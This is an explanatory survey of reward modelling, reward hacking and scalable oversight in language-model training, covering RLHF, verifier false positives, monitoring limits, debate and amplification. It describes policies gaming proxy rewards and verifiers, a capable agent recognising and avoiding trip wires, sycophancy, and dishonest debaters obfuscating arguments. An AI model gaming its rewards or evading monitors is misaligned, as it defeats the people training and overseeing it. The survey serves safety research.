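# Training signals meant to resist gaming: scalable oversight compared with learned reward models of human preference

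## Reward models, reward hacking and the alternatives

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries things, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and the system being trained is called the policy. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text, mostly to make its answers more useful. This requires a way to score answers, but for most requests, such as for a summary or a tactful reply, nobody can write a formula for the score.

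Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by learning the reward from people. Human raters compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the policy is then trained to raise the reward model's score. RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT, but it is well known that policies learn to score highly without doing the task well. Researchers have proposed other training signals that they hope will be harder to exploit, such as checking answers with programs or having models debate each other.

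### Building a reward model

InstructGPT, a line of models that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, set the standard method for training language models on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The training set covered 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed its last layer, which normally picks the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

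To get from choices between pairs to a number for each output, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

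If the reward model gives output A a score of 2.0 and output B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater would pick A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so training changes the model more when it gave the rater's choice a low probability.

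In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have, on outputs of the kind they were trained on. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new raters with 69.6%.

### The RLHF objective

With the reward model in hand, training looks for the policy π that maximises:

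E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score that the reward model gives to such answers. This term trains the policy to write answers that score well. The second term is a penalty for drifting from πref, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under πref, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's answers. For an answer that the policy is ten times as likely to write as the starting model was, the logarithm is log 10, or about 2.3. The constant β weights this penalty against the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

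Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty specifically to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty is crude because it measures only how far an answer is from what the starting model would have written, not how good the answer is. A true answer and a false one receive the same penalty if they are equally far from the starting model's output.

The mathematics also shows that the objective can greatly amplify a small error. In the exact solution that Lambert derives, each answer's probability under the starting model is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the starting model, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. At β = 1, the policy would write the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other, which is the same 73-to-27 split that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts among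 raters. At β = 0.1, it would write that answer about 22,000 times as often, turning a mild preference among raters into a near certainty. If the reward model had ranked the two answers wrongly, the policy would almost always give the worse one.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The standard illustration of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score was a good enough measure of racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more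 than human players.

The points in that game were a proxy reward, the score that training uses in place of the quality the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy. In this notation, hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward outputs that raise r̃ and lower r*.

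A verifier is anything that decides whether an output meets a requirement, such as a program, a proof checker or a model applying written criteria. A false positive is a single wrong output that the verifier or judge accepts. If someone had used the CoastRunners score to check whether the boat had raced well, every lap of the lagoon would have been a false positive.

The failure came from assuming that scoring points and racing would go together, as they do when people play the game the way they usually do. The program counted the points correctly, and the learning algorithm did its job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of such failures, describes a similar case with a cleaning robot. An office ordinarily gets cleaner in proportion to the bleach the robot uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law,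 the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

### Why a single learned score is exposed

A reward model has the CoastRunners problem in a harder form, for three separate reasons.

A reward model learns what raters approve of, which can differ from what is true. Raters reward what looks right to them in the time they have. Their instructions also affect what the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned from a different standard than the one the team cared about most. Still, on tasks where the prompt contained all the needed information, the trained models invented facts about half as often as the original GPT-3 (21% against 41%), so what raters approved of was not very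 far from what was true. A clearer failure came in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts how it congratulated a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive.

The reward model also stays fixed while the policy changes. It learns from comparisons between outputs that existed when the raters did their work. As training goes on, the policy begins to write text unlike any of those outputs, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. *Concrete Problems* describes a mismatch between a potentially powerful agent and a reward function that is "a static object", unable to respond to attempts to game it. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. The InstructGPT team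 describes doing this repeatedly, although most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The reward model is still fixed between rounds, and it may also be much smaller than the policy. All of InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion.

A reward model also repeats its errors. If it overrates long, confident answers, it does so on every prompt where such an answer is possible, and training pushes the policy toward them each time, whereas a rater who is fooled by one long, confident, wrong answer makes a single mistake. Lambert lists verbosity and a confident tone among the typical results, along with policies that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly.

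### AI judges

Instead of a reward model, many recent experiments use an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to grade outputs. A reward model learns a scoring function from human comparisons and returns only a number, whereas an AI judge receives written instructions ("evaluate the quality of the responses", "do not allow the length to influence you") and writes out a verdict, often with its reasoning. Developers can change what the judge rewards by editing its prompt. Training on a judge's grades is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, which trained the reward model on a language model's choices between pairs of outputs instead of human choices. The judge's grade can also serve as the reward directly. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*,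 sample their judge eight times on each output and use the share of favourable votes as the reward.

AI feedback is attractive largely because it costs less than human feedback. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but has a lot of bias. For example, a language model may prefer its own answers to those of other models.

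Random errors (noise) tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a policy can learn to exploit consistent errors (bias). A reward model fitted to noisy human choices picks up errors of its own, and these are as consistent as an AI judge's. Lambert's rule concerns only the raw data, so it doesn't establish that an AI judge is easier to exploit than a reward model. Experiments are needed to settle that, and a method that beats an AI judge may not beat a reward model trained on human preferences.

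### Accuracy and robustness under optimisation

People often confuse a training signal's accuracy on ordinary outputs with its robustness under optimisation. Accuracy is how often the reward model or judge is right about a typical answer. Robustness is whether it still judges answers correctly after a policy has been trained to score highly on it.

A judge that does well on a benchmark can still fail when answers are selected to maximize its score. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of a model's ordinary answers, and the remaining 2% are wrong answers containing a trick that earns the top score. Best-of-n sampling optimizes against the judge without any training, by drawing n answers to each question and keeping the one the judge scores highest. With 64 draws, the chance that at least one answer contains the trick is about 73%, and whenever one does, a wrong answer is selected. With 256 draws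 the chance is above 99%, so nearly every selected answer is wrong, even though the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers hasn't changed.

Something like this happened in an experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a policy on mathematics problems against a frozen AI judge, keeping the correct answers out of training to use as ground truth. As the reward rose, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth steadily fell, although only the policy's answers had changed. These measurements come from problems held out of training, so the policy had not just memorised the training problems. Lambert likewise distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. An over-optimised policy really has become better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones. In RLHF too, the score usually keeps rising after quality has peaked.

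A training signal can also be robust without being accurate. A judge that decided by coin flip would be impossible to exploit, but its verdicts would be useless. A good training signal needs both properties, and even a careful test of accuracy does not establish robustness.

### Scalable oversight

Both properties are harder to secure, and even to measure, when nobody can readily tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving correct feedback on work that the overseer cannot easily check. In *Concrete Problems*, the difficulty is that checking takes too long. The developers would like to reward a cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but they cannot arrange such an inspection for every training example, so they use quicker signals such as visible dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language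 Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its now usual sense, in which the difficulty is the overseer's limited ability, because the systems may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills that the task needs.

Researchers need a way to study scalable oversight while they can still check the results. One design is sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues took from an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It uses a model that knows more than the people overseeing it but less than a group of experts. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the results at the end. In a simplified trial with exam and reading questions, where existing answer keys replaced the experts, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than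 they did unaided. The trial didn't train a policy against these people's judgments, so it tested their accuracy but not their robustness to gaming.

### The alternatives

The proposed replacements fall into four families, and they differ in which of the weaknesses above they try to remove.

**Program-checked rewards.** In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as an answer checker or a suite of software tests decides the reward. Tone and flattery don't raise it, and DeepSeek's R1 and other models that reason at length before answering gained much of their skill through this method. It works only where someone can write the check, and the reward reflects only what the program checks. Wang and colleagues observe that a lucky guess with invented reasoning receives the same reward as a sound derivation.

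**Rubrics and step-level feedback.** A rubric reward replaces one overall judgment with a weighted sum of yes-or-no judgments on written criteria. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a request to suggest museum exhibits, requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution instead of only on the final result. Both methods usually still rely on a learned or prompted model as the judge, but each judgment is narrower.

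**Critique and debate.** Debate helps a judge evaluate an answer by having a proposer defend it and a critic attack it. The judge then decides who wins. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the proposer does not win. The critic therefore gains by pointing out flaws that a policy would otherwise exploit, but also by persuading the judge of flaws that do not exist. The game has formal guarantees under certain idealised assumptions.

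**Detectors added to the reward.** Developers can keep the existing reward, add a second model or program that looks for cheating, and penalise any it finds. *Concrete Problems* suggested two forerunners of this idea. One combines several rewards, for instance by taking the lowest, so that a trick has to work on all of them at once. The other is a trip wire, a weakness that developers plant and monitor. The paper warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while continuing to cause less obvious harm.

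## Theory: when an imperfect reward gets exploited

For almost any reward that differs from what the developers want, there is a policy that scores better on it while doing worse work. This applies to a reward model trained on human preferences, an AI judge's grades and a test suite, because the proofs depend only on the proxy reward and the true reward, not on where they come from. Theory alone is therefore not enough to rank the alternatives to RLHF. It does help explain which errors are dangerous and how little a developer learns from seeing the reward go up.

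### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J̃(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, so raising it can never lower the true reward.

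A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. The robot can clean any combination of rooms, which gives it eight possible policies. Suppose the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. Switching from one policy to another then never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. At worst, the robot cleans another room instead of the kitchen, which leaves the true reward unchanged. But if the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though the true reward is lower.

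Even the two-room reward fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first robot gets the higher proxy reward even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Average reward is linear in these coordinates, so each reward rises at a constant rate in a fixed direction. If the two directions differ even slightly, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers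 the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because such changes are still possible among them. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but this is little help with language models, which choose words at random, with probabilities that change by small amounts in training.

The definition is very strict, as its inventors admit. A reward counts as hackable even if the possible loss of true reward is tiny, or if the loss arises only between two policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would do more good and earn less reward than one that washed them. Nearly every reward in use is hackable in this sense, so the definition can't be used to tell good rewards from bad ones.

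### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that developers choose a proxy reward because it tracks quality on behaviour they have seen. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A policy that does only slightly better than the reference policy is disappointing but doesn't count as hacking.

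Laidlaw and colleagues give one example in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation did not cover that case.

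This is the argument for limiting how far a policy departs from its reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. It divides each action's frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the reference policy, subtracts one, and averages the result over the actions the new policy takes. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

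RLHF normally uses the KL divergence for this purpose. KL uses a logarithm, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes only about 6.9 to it, compared with 999 to χ². A KL penalty is therefore much weaker on the rare, strange outputs where a proxy is least reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues also constrain the situations a policy reaches, as well as its individual choices. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. This distinction matters for agents that take many steps but disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

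Their RLHF experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, so it tested a learned reward model, but without fresh human judgments. Training without a penalty reduced the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. The best setting of each penalty raised it to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ², so the choice between penalties mattered far less than having one. The researchers picked these settings by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. The bound has a similar drawback, because r is unknown without some measurements of true quality. A policy held close to its reference may also have little room to improve.

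### Errors at a fixed rate

A verifier that only accepts or rejects allows a sharper result. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. It samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The analysis relies on Youden's index, a statistic originally used to rate diagnostic tests:

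J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (This J has nothing to do with the average reward J(π) above.) With a reward of 1 for acceptance, J is simply how much more reward a right answer earns on average than a wrong one. If w is the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong, then

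dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything apart from J is positive as long as the policy gets some answers right and some wrong, so the sign of J decides the direction of training. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, nothing changes on average, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over.

When J is positive, errors affect only the speed of learning. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors, learning did reverse at J = 0. Real test suites that miss bugs usually still have a positive J, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found no increase in wrong answers when training on such suites.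 With a KL penalty, however, errors also lower the final accuracy, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors.

The important assumption is that the verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. Rad and colleagues allow that error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction at each moment. But exploitation happens through this drift, because the policy can change which wrong answers it produces, and the false-positive rate changes with them.

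Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and its verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65. Now the policy learns a trick that makes 90% of its wrong answers acceptable. The reward rises to 0.93, although the policy is right exactly as often as before. A policy that had really improved could earn the same reward with an accuracy of about 97%:

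| | At the start | After learning the trick | After real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Mean reward | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 88% | 61% | 99% |
| Youden's index J | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The verifier is the same program in all three columns. A developer who measured its error rates before training and then watched the reward reach 0.93 would conclude that the policy was almost always right. J has also fallen almost to zero, so training now does little to improve the policy. If the trick worked 98% of the time, J would be −0.03, and training would start to replace right answers with wrong ones.

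### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a policy shifts toward false positives in this way. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every right answer, and they treat training as exact gradient ascent in continuous time. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the mean reward, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are false positives. The policy is then right with probability p(1 − q). With dots for rates of change, this probability falls when

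p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted answers get worse, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. For example, if p rises from 0.67 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward improves but the share of right answers falls from 47% to 44%.

Whether q grows depends on how the policy's parameters link three groups of answers: right answers (G), false positives (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, the direction in which a change to the parameters makes that group more likely fastest. The share of false positives grows exactly when

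(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term with q is never negative. False positives earn reward like any other accepted answer, so the more of them there are, the more they influence the next update. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when false positives show the features that distinguish right answers from rejected ones even more strongly than right answers do. For instance, if programs pass mainly by handling the inputs in the visible tests, a program that only memorises those inputs shows that feature more strongly. If the term is sufficiently negative, false positives become less common even though the verifier keeps rewarding them.

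In a small simulated task, Moya and colleagues began with two thirds of answers accepted and varied the share of those that were false positives. When the share was 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. They first taught the model to copy the hint, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. Afterward, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. Because the model had already learned to copy the hint, the experiment shows how reinforcement learning amplifies a known trick but doesn't show how a policy discovers one.

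### What the training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell whether this is happening from training data that contain only prompts, answers, verdicts and quantities computed from them. Consider two possible worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the policy gets the same updates and training leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither.

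The developer can know that false positives exist without knowing which answers they are. For any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong, swapping the labels again leaves the record unchanged, so for any accepted answer, a monitor is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings. No remedy is guaranteed either, because an update that removes false positives under one labelling removes right answers under the other.

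A KL penalty has the same limitation, since it contains no information about correctness. If the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.02, the probability of a false positive can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 100 points, which doesn't restrict the probability at all.

These results concern guarantees across every possible labelling, so a monitor may still do well on a particular task. Someone who reads a program and knows what it is supposed to do can rule out many labellings that the verdicts leave open. Likewise, critics and cheating detectors can improve on a verifier only if they add information about correctness that its verdicts lack.

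### What audits add

The most direct source of such information is an audit, in which someone determines whether accepted answers are right. In the example above, an audit of 100 accepted answers would find about 12 wrong ones at the start and 39 after the policy learned the trick, even though the reward curve looks like a success.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training. They compute the change to the policy that would most reduce the probability of the false positives found in audits. They then remove the part that would alter how fast the verifier's acceptance rate is growing, and add the rest to the normal update. Since every accepted answer is either right or a false positive, the probability taken from false positives goes to right answers. In one of their simulations, the correction without the removal step at first suppressed right answers too, because both kinds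 of answer depended on the same parameters.

The guarantee requires audits that cover all the false positives the policy produces, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the verifier's reward. Full coverage was not necessary in the digit task, where accuracy reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. However, sparser audits give noisier corrections. The theory also assumes that the auditor is always right. Such an auditor is easy to provide for digit replacement but missing in scalable oversight, where the auditor may share the verifier's blind spots.

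### The compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues offer a broader explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. In what they call objective compression, a reward reduces the many features of good work, such as truth, tone and safety, to a single score, so different behaviours receive the same score. Optimisation amplification then pushes the policy toward whichever of these behaviours is easiest to produce. Finally, in co-adaptation, evaluators and policies adjust to each other over repeated rounds of training, which may entrench shared blind spots instead of removing them.

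The hypothesis predicts that reward hacking occurs in RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR alike, and that it gets worse as policies become more capable and training more intense. It also predicts that hacking progresses from padding and flattery to invented reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with the tests or tools that produce the reward. Rewards that preserve more distinctions should be harder to exploit, which would favour rubrics and step-level feedback over a single overall score.

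This is a way of organising known failures, not a theorem. It includes no measure of compression, so it can't be used to calculate whether a ten-item rubric discards less information than a reward model. Losing information also isn't always harmful. The cleaning robot's reward ignored the kitchen but was still unhackable as long as the robot had only eight policies. After reviewing the training studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. A crude check with errors the policy can't exploit may therefore be safer than a detailed check with one loophole that it can exploit.

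### Possible and actual exploitation

None of these results predicts whether a particular policy will find a particular flaw. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The condition Moya and colleagues derive describes the next moment of training, and checking it requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi consider the field's largest gap to be the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO-style training.

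Whether a flawed reward gets exploited depends heavily on how often the policy produces a trick before training has rewarded it, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already does at least occasionally. If a policy produces a trick once in a million answers, and a training run samples 500,000 answers, the chance that the trick appears even once is about 39%. A policy that produces it once in a thousand answers will produce it about 500 times in the same run, even though the verifier and its flaw are the same.

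## Theory: what debate and task decomposition guarantee

A reward model stays fixed while the policy learns to exploit its mistakes. In debate, a second model, the critic, is trained alongside the proposer and earns reward by showing the judge flaws in the proposer's reasoning. If the proposer learns to hide a gap, the critic can win by exposing it. The judge also learns things from the critic that the proposer had reason to leave out. Whether honesty is then the best strategy is partly a mathematical question, which theorists have studied under increasingly realistic assumptions.

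### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game between two models. Each model answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters cannot both gain by deceiving the judge together. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

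In one example of debate, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can follow each reply.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and not others. The proposal also requires debaters of similar strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same model for both roles meets this requirement.

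"AI Safety via Debate" tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image then argued for different digits, one of them right, by revealing three pixels each. With debate, the classifier favoured the right digit on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could pick the most promising of nine false digits. The figure was 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. The debaters were untrained and chose pixels by search, and the judge was neither a reward model trained on preferences nor an AI judge. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas debaters who use words can lie about anything they describe.

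### What optimal debate can decide

The main argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. Complexity theorists treat a computation as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a judge can check in polynomial time. For example, a large Sudoku grid can be hard to fill in, but a completed one is easy to check. A judge limited to polynomial time can therefore decide NP problems with the help of a single advocate who presents such a proof.

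PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and is thought to be much larger. One PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. No single list of moves proves this, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every possible reply. If H is the judge's procedure and q the question, a lone advocate has to find an x for which H(q, x) = 1. In a debate, the proposer wins under optimal play if

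∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) = 1

The proposer wins if it can make a statement x such that, whatever the critic replies (y), the proposer has an answer (z), and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues prove that with optimal play and polynomially many turns, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE.

They illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose a proposer claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. The critic asks for the count in each half of the range, picks a half where the count is false, and repeats this until a single number is left:

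| Range in dispute | Claimed count | Claims for the two halves | True counts for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The proposer now has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge checks that 9 = 3 × 3, and the proposer loses. The judge has done four additions and examined one number. For a range of a trillion numbers, about 40 halvings would be enough.

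The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let the proposer write out every step of a computation and the critic point to one faulty step. For a computation built from about a million elementary logical operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the critic disputes and three more to check it. They prove that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge can settle any question that efficient debate can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

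A lone advocate can also solve problems beyond NP if the judge may ask random follow-up questions. Like debate, these interactive proofs reach PSPACE for tasks with a complete mathematical definition. But the proof of this result fails when some steps depend on human judgement, which theorists model as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it works. The debate theorem still holds with an oracle, which is the main theoretical reason for adding a second debater.

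### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in detail in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Someone who cannot answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones. They ask copies of the current model these easier questions and combine the replies, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first the model's replies are useless, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and these answers become the next training data.

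Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. A hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up real tasks this way.

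Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to RLHF. It grew out of the research plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each trained agent then helps provide feedback for its successor on harder tasks. For example, an agent that has learned to check citations could help people judge literature reviews. Their judgements would train a reward model for the agent that writes the reviews.

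In both methods, mistakes on easy tasks carry over to hard ones. Suppose an answer depends on four subanswers, each of these on four more, and so on for three levels, with 64 answers at the bottom. If each of those is wrong 1% of the time, independently, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only 53% of the time. Amplification also needs training questions that cover the subquestions people will ask, or the model will answer those subquestions badly. In recursive reward modelling, the next agent is trained to maximise a reward model that reflects the helper agent's mistakes, so training may amplify them. A debate critic has an incentive to find the faulty subanswer, whereas the person in amplification only combines the answers.

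### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, the critic has to know which half of the range contains the false count. The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows this. A real critic may know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the error. After running debates between people in 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often create this situation on purpose. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

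Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest proposer claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and splits the claim into two parts, that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one part is false, but if a critic could always identify a false part, it could find a factor after about a thousand such splits. An honest critic can therefore say only that there is a mistake in at least one of the parts.

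Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Their physics debates worried them more, because for every question they studied, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that they couldn't tell apart from an honest one. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible subclaims, each of which has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is false. With enough subclaims, several of those supporting the answer are false, and nobody knows which ones.

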